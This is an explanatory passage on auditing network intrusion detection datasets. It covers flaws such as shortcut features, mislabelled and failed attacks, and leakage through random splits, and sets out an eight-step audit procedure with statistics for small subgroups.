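Explanations work best when an analyst already suspects a particular attribute. A dataset audit, a systematic check of a dataset's sources, labels and correlations, can identify suspect attributes before anyone tunes a detector. Flood and colleagues audited seven widely cited intrusion datasets in unusual detail and found problems in all of them. Other studies have measured how much such problems can inflate detectors' scores.

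### Six flaws in seven datasets

Flood and colleagues examined more than 65 kinds of attack by hand. For each, they grouped flows with similar byte counts and destination ports, picked a flow at random from each group, and found its packets in the original recording. They then checked whether the packets matched the label and whether the attack had worked. They describe six flaws:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | How they measure it |
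|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | A tool repeats an attack with the same settings | Average similarity of random pairs of flows within a cluster |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails and leaves nearly identical flows | Share of pairs with a similarity above 0.95, in the worst cluster |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to how the attack works gives it away | Best F1 score of a random forest that uses one feature |
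| Wrong labels | The label does not describe the flow | Share of flows whose four nearest neighbors mostly have another label, counting ties |
| Unclear ground truth | Background traffic has an attack label | Share of flows sent to the ports of common background services |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look different | Share of packets that a machine had to send again |

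For four of these measures, the next table shows how many attack classes reach an illustrative cutoff. The totals vary because some classes were too small to score.

| Dataset | One feature gives F1 of at least 0.95 | At least 95% of pairs nearly identical | At least 30% of labels suspect | At least 30% background traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| ToN-IoT | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
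| Bot-IoT | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| CTU-13 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| ISCX 2012 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A single feature was enough in 38 of 65 classes. When Flood and colleagues ran the same test on 12 general anomaly-detection datasets, most of them with real measurements, only one reached 0.95. Average similarity was at least 0.9 in 45 of the 65 classes. Artificial diversity was most obvious in Bot-IoT and CIC-IDS2017, where machines retransmitted more than 34% and 15% of TCP packets, respectively, compared with a normal rate of at most about 3%.

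A high score for one feature does not always reflect a real property of the attack. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial TCP window size identifies traffic from the denial-of-service tool Hulk almost perfectly. CIC-IDS2017 contains the same attack, but a random forest using the same feature detects none of its Hulk flows.

The automatic measures can also be wrong. Flood and colleagues set CTU-13 aside as a test while designing them, and the background-traffic measure raised false alarms for about 20% of that dataset, where some of the domain lookups really are part of an attack. The measure can also miss problems. It gives 3% for denial-of-service traffic in ToN-IoT, but the manual check found that 55% of the working flows in that class were ordinary domain lookups. The measure probably missed them because most flows in the class had failed.

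Failed attacks were common. For example, some of the password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 targeted a closed port, so every attempt looks the same. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used the seven datasets and found no sign that the researchers knew they were training on failed attacks.

### Effects on published systems

They then re-examined four published systems. One was LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks from 100 packet features. A random forest with three features matched its accuracy of 99.7% on CIC-IDS2017. All the attacks in that part of the dataset request the same web page, so 97% of the replies are within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurs in the benign traffic.

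The second system, AJSMA, alters attack records to evade detectors. On UNSW-NB15, it succeeded 79% of the time against neural networks other than the one it used to plan the changes, and 17% of the time against decision trees. Flood and colleagues gave the attacks the protocol and TTL values of benign traffic, which worked every time.

A third system learned to detect a new kind of attack from 100 examples. It was 88% accurate, 6 percentage points better than an ordinary neural network. Its lead fell to 1.5 points after Flood and colleagues removed suspect features, along with flows that appeared under several attack labels. With longer training, the ordinary network then outperformed the system.

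The fourth system, CADE, looks for attacks unlike those in its training data. These are its F1 scores on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and on a version in which other researchers had corrected the labels and flow records:

| New attack | Original, with timestamp | Original, no timestamp | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, no timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
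| Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Flood and colleagues conclude that performance fell severely in every setup except the original one. The figures are more mixed, because removing the timestamp from the corrected data made almost no difference for two of the attacks. Tests on the original data alone would have exaggerated how much CADE depends on the timestamp.

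### A score for variety

The audit became part of a doctoral thesis, in which Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, added a score for the variety within a class. A neural network first compresses each example into $d = 16$ numbers. Flood then measures how well each number predicts each of the others, using $R^2$, the share of variation that a prediction explains. The thesis defines the score through the eigenvalues of a matrix, but their sum simplifies to an average over all pairs:

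$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(1-\min(R^2_{ij},R^2_{ji})\right).$$

A score near 0 means the numbers largely determine one another, and a score near 1 means they are almost unrelated. Images of handwritten digits from a standard beginner's dataset scored between 0.23 and 0.59, depending on the digit. The attack classes from CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 scored between 0 and 0.07. Real Internet traffic scored as high as 0.26, but real domain lookups scored only 0.07 and real file-sharing traffic 0.02, so a low score does not prove that traffic is artificial.

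Flood also generated denial-of-service attacks with 125 combinations of page size and connection speed, which raised the score to 0.14. A random forest that used packet sizes had an F1 score of 1.0 on the Hulk attacks in CIC-IDS2017, but 0.681 when Flood mixed the new attacks with real traffic. Both the attacks and the background traffic changed, so greater variety may not account for the whole drop.

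### One threshold on one feature

In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) tested how well the simplest possible models performed on 17 security datasets. Each model makes one comparison, such as whether a flow has more than a certain number of bytes. They also averaged the outputs of all the one-comparison models that beat guessing. Before training, they stripped many of the datasets of metadata and other features they considered shortcuts.

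| Dataset | AUC of best single comparison | AUC of the average |
|---|---|---|
| USB-IDS-1 (denial of service) | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, distributed denial of service | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| CIC-MalMem2022 (malware in computer memory) | above 0.987 | 0.996 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.819 | 0.929 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| CTU-13 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best results leave complex models almost no room for improvement. But most of the figures in the paper's summary are averages, which can involve dozens of comparisons. The paper also relies on other researchers' published scores for complex models instead of running them on the same data, as Flood and colleagues did with LUCID.

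More varied data made the task harder. When D'hooge and colleagues pooled distributed denial-of-service attacks from three datasets, the best single comparison had an AUC of only 0.728.

Their models did no better than chance on CTU-13, but this does not support their conclusion that no method could do well on it, because a single threshold can miss patterns that a random forest finds. In the audit by Flood and colleagues, a random forest using one feature reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 on five CTU-13 attack classes. The two tests are not directly comparable, since the audit drew on more features and tested each class separately, but an auditor should try both kinds of model.

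### Holding out whole attacks

A random split of an intrusion dataset usually puts flows from the same attack in both the training and test sets. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of this overlap by holding out one whole attack at a time. Where a dataset did not identify separate attacks, Campos kept each day's traffic together.

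With a random split of CIC-IDS2017, a random forest had an F1 score of 0.997. With whole attacks held out, the best random forest scored 0.519 and the best XGBoost model 0.596. The table compares the best results on three datasets with the score of a rule that flags every flow, calculated from Campos's counts:

| Dataset | Share of flows that are attacks | F1 of flagging everything | Best F1, whole attacks held out |
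|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 24% | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 58% | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The result for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 looks better than the one for CIC-IDS2017, but it is barely above the score for flagging everything.

The random split can't account for the whole drop from 0.997. In the stricter test, some held-out attacks used tools absent from the training data, and Campos also changed the models' settings and discarded some benign training flows. Errors in the dataset also contributed, since the score on the corrected version was 0.95 under the same test. That version contains only successful attacks, which may be easier to detect.

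On UNSW-NB15, a random forest separated attacks from benign traffic with an average recall of 99.3% over the two classes, but its average recall for classifying the type of attack was 38.2%. Campos does not mention removing the time-to-live (TTL) features, so the model may have separated the classes by identifying the machines that sent the traffic. Holding out attacks doesn't prevent this if the same machines send all of them.

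In a cross-site scripting attack, an attacker inserts code into a web page. Detectors found a relatively large share of these attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even though the code is in the packet contents and the features do not describe those contents. Campos suspects that the detectors had learned how the attacks were generated.

Campos also trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The random forest scored 0.776, again only slightly better than flagging everything, and XGBoost scored 0.381. With the datasets swapped, the random forest scored 0.459 and XGBoost scored 0.274, compared with 0.33 for flagging everything.

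### An audit in eight steps

An auditor can begin with simple counts and leave the expensive tests until later:

1. List where the examples in each class came from. This reveals sources that supply only one label. In *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), all 6,835 malicious programs came from one collection and the 1,212 benign programs came from four others, so the source determines every label. The list should also cover later filtering, which kept 26% of those malicious programs and 60% of the benign ones. It can't reveal a bias within a source, such as a testbed in which certain machines always attack.

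2. Count the examples for every combination of attribute value and label, and mark the cells that are small or empty. This shows which comparisons are impossible, such as the false-positive rate for addresses without HTTPS in PhiUSIIL. It can miss attributes that predict the label only in combination.

3. Compare the single-attribute rule with the majority guess and the full model. For domain age in the online-shop data, the rule came within about five percentage points of the best full model. The comparison shows how much accuracy the attribute could supply, but not whether the full model uses it. It can also miss an attribute whose groups have very different error rates, as with age in the bank-account data.

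4. Train a model on metadata alone, such as addresses, times and file names. In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model that used only ports, IP addresses and timestamps scored 0.984 on an intrusion dataset called Kitsune. The timestamps revealed which recording session a flow came from, and each session had its own type of attack. Without them, the score was 0.662. The paper attributes that score to genuine traffic patterns, but ports and addresses are metadata too. This step misses shortcuts in the other features.

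5. Take examples from one class and train a model to predict their source. Because they all have the same label, the model can't succeed by telling attacks from benign examples. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) reports that models can separate programs solely by whether they belong to the operating system, a common source of benign files. A successful prediction shows that the sources differ, but not that a detector uses the difference. The test is impossible if the whole class comes from one source.

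6. Remove the attribute and try to predict it from the remaining features. This finds proxies, and the resulting AUC is one of the three measures in the Data Bias Profile. A weak model can miss a proxy that a stronger detector would use. The auditor should repeat the test after each removal, because Atif and Ali found that removing more suspect features could make a detector transfer worse.

7. Report the detector's errors in every cell of the attribute-label table. This reveals harm to a group that the overall accuracy hides. It can mislead if the labels are wrong more often for one group, and it says little about small cells.

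8. Test the detector on data that someone else collected. This can expose shortcuts that the earlier steps missed, including ones that involve unrecorded attributes. A drop in performance may also come from new kinds of attack or different labeling rules. A good result is weaker evidence if both datasets have the same bias, as two phishing datasets would if both took their legitimate addresses from lists of popular sites.

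Some columns should never be used as input to a detector. Roy and Minu excluded 17 such columns before their tests, including row numbers and the recorded start times of attacks. An auditor should still include these columns when training a model on metadata, since they may show how the creators arranged the dataset.

### Error rates in small cells

The online-shop dataset has 86 honest shops with young domains. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 15% of them. The usual 95% interval for the true rate is

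$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times 0.85}{86}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.075,$$

or from 7.5% to 22.5%. The detector might flag one honest new shop in 13 or more than one in five. To narrow the interval to plus or minus 2 points, an auditor would need about 1,225 such shops.

Even this interval requires testing the detector on all 86 shops. A test set with 20% of the data would contain about 17 of them, and the formula would give plus or minus 17 points. The lower limit would then be below zero, a sign that the formula doesn't work for so few examples. Cross-validation helps because it divides the data into parts and tests each part with a model trained on the others, so every shop is tested.

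The formula also fails when there are no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of 86 correct results in a row is $(1-p)^{86}$. That chance falls to 5% at $p = 3.4\%$, so a rate of up to about 3.4% would still be plausible.

An empty cell permits no estimate at all. Any error rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with having no examples.

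A large cell can have the same problem as a small one if its examples are closely related. CIC-IDS2017 has 251,723 denial-of-service flows from five attacks. If the attacks are equal in size and a detector's errors on any two flows from the same attack have a correlation $\rho$, the number of independent flows that would be equally informative is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total and $m$ is the number of flows per attack. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 251,723 flows are worth about 50 independent ones.

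### Why balancing can't supply missing examples

If an auditor discards legitimate addresses from PhiUSIIL until the two classes are equal in size, the dataset still has no legitimate addresses without HTTPS. Reweighting can't help either, because there are no such examples to weight. The reweighting formula that divides by how often a group and label occur together would divide by zero.

Reweighting a cell that has only a few examples gives them more influence on a model but adds no information. In the online-shop data, giving all four cells the same total weight means counting each honest young shop about 5.5 times as much as an honest older one. The effective sample size for the 1,140 shops is then 551, using the standard formula of the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weighted average is therefore about as precise as an unweighted one from 551 shops,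 and the interval for the 86 honest young shops does not change.

Copying examples can make estimates from the data look more precise than they are. Ten copies of each of the 86 shops would produce 860 rows, and the interval would appear to shrink to plus or minus 2.4 points.

SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, but it can't add behavior that the originals lack. Flood and colleagues tried it on a small attack class in CIC-IDS2017 in which 72.7% of the flows had the same value for one length feature. Afterwards, 71.4% still did.

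### Attributes that nobody recorded

An auditor can't count an attribute that isn't in the data, but clustering can sometimes suggest where one is missing. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, looked for groups within the benign traffic of three intrusion datasets. One clustering method found three groups in NSL-KDD, four in UNSW-NB15 and six in CIC-IDS2017. In UNSW-NB15, TTL and use of the UDP protocol differed in importance between two of the groups, which could mean that different machines or services produced the traffic in each.

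But the number of groups depends heavily on the method. A second method found 75 groups in NSL-KDD. Training a random forest with the groups as separate labels did not raise its accuracy on any of the datasets. The researchers did not report false-positive rates for each group, so one group could still have a higher rate.

Privacy rules can prevent an auditor from collecting an attribute that clearly matters. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, prohibits processing data about ethnicity or health unless an exception applies. Where the law allows it, an organization could ask a sample of volunteers for this information and keep their answers from the detector's developers. The sample has to provide enough data for every cell, and people who have reason to distrust the organization may be less likely to volunteer.

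Guessing the protected attribute would make differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and an auditor assigns 80% of each group correctly. Each assigned group is then 80% one real group and 20% the other. If the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's errors, a real gap of 10 percentage points in false-positive rates would appear as 6 points.

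### False alarms and genuine correlations

An auditor who tests many attributes will find some correlations by chance. If 50 independent attributes have no relation to the label, testing each at the 5% level produces 2.5 false alarms on average and a 92% chance of at least one. Testing each at the 0.1% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but makes real correlations in small cells easier to miss.

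Very large datasets have the opposite problem, because almost any correlation is statistically significant. With PhiUSIIL's 235,795 addresses, a phi coefficient of 0.005 would be significant at the 5% level, although it would make no practical difference. The auditor should therefore report the size of each correlation and check the important ones on new data.

No statistical test can determine whether a detector may legitimately use a correlation. Flood and colleagues recommend that researchers explain how each important feature relates to the way the attack works, and discard features whose influence they can't explain. This is reasonable advice, but researchers can easily invent a plausible explanation after seeing the results. An explanation is more convincing if they write it down beforehand and then test the feature on attacks run with other tools and settings.

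Flood and colleagues also suggest changing a feature slightly to see how quickly the detector fails. In ISCX 2012, a random forest recognized attacks on a web server mainly by the number of bytes sent in each direction. Small changes to those numbers, which an attacker could easily make, sharply reduced its F1 score. They take this as a sign of a shortcut, but attackers can also change features that are genuine signs of an attack, so the test is better evidence that a detector is easy to evade than that it relies on a shortcut.

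### What documentation adds

Good documentation can save an auditor from reconstructing how a dataset was made. CTU-13's very detailed labels made it much easier for Flood and colleagues to examine. They recommend that creators document the source of the traffic, explain how the test scenarios differ, mark failed attacks, and provide filters for finding each attack in the original recording. They also recommend including normal use of every attacked service, which would fill some of the empty cells.

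Documentation can be wrong, so an auditor still has to compare it with the data. According to the documentation for ISCX 2012, one attack overwhelmed a web server with incomplete requests, but Flood and colleagues found only complete requests in the recording.

Later processing can also remove information that the original creators provided. Campos could not use a standardized version of several intrusion datasets because it puts all the flows in one file without preserving the time boundaries between attacks, which made it impossible to hold out whole attacks.

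An organization that can't publish individual records under privacy rules may still be able to publish the attribute-label table, combining the smallest cells so that nobody can be identified. Researchers could then calculate the single-attribute rule and see which error rates the data can't support. They might also be less likely to choose a dataset just because it gives good results. *Recurrent Biases and Fallacies in Dataset-Driven Intrusion Detection Research* (Muhammad, 2026) lists cherry-picking, sampling bias and neglect of base rates among five errors that recur in studies from 2020 to 2024.

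Developers can also turn an audit finding into an automatic test. After finding the timestamp problem in Kitsune, *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* added a test that fails if anyone puts an absolute timestamp back into the training features.
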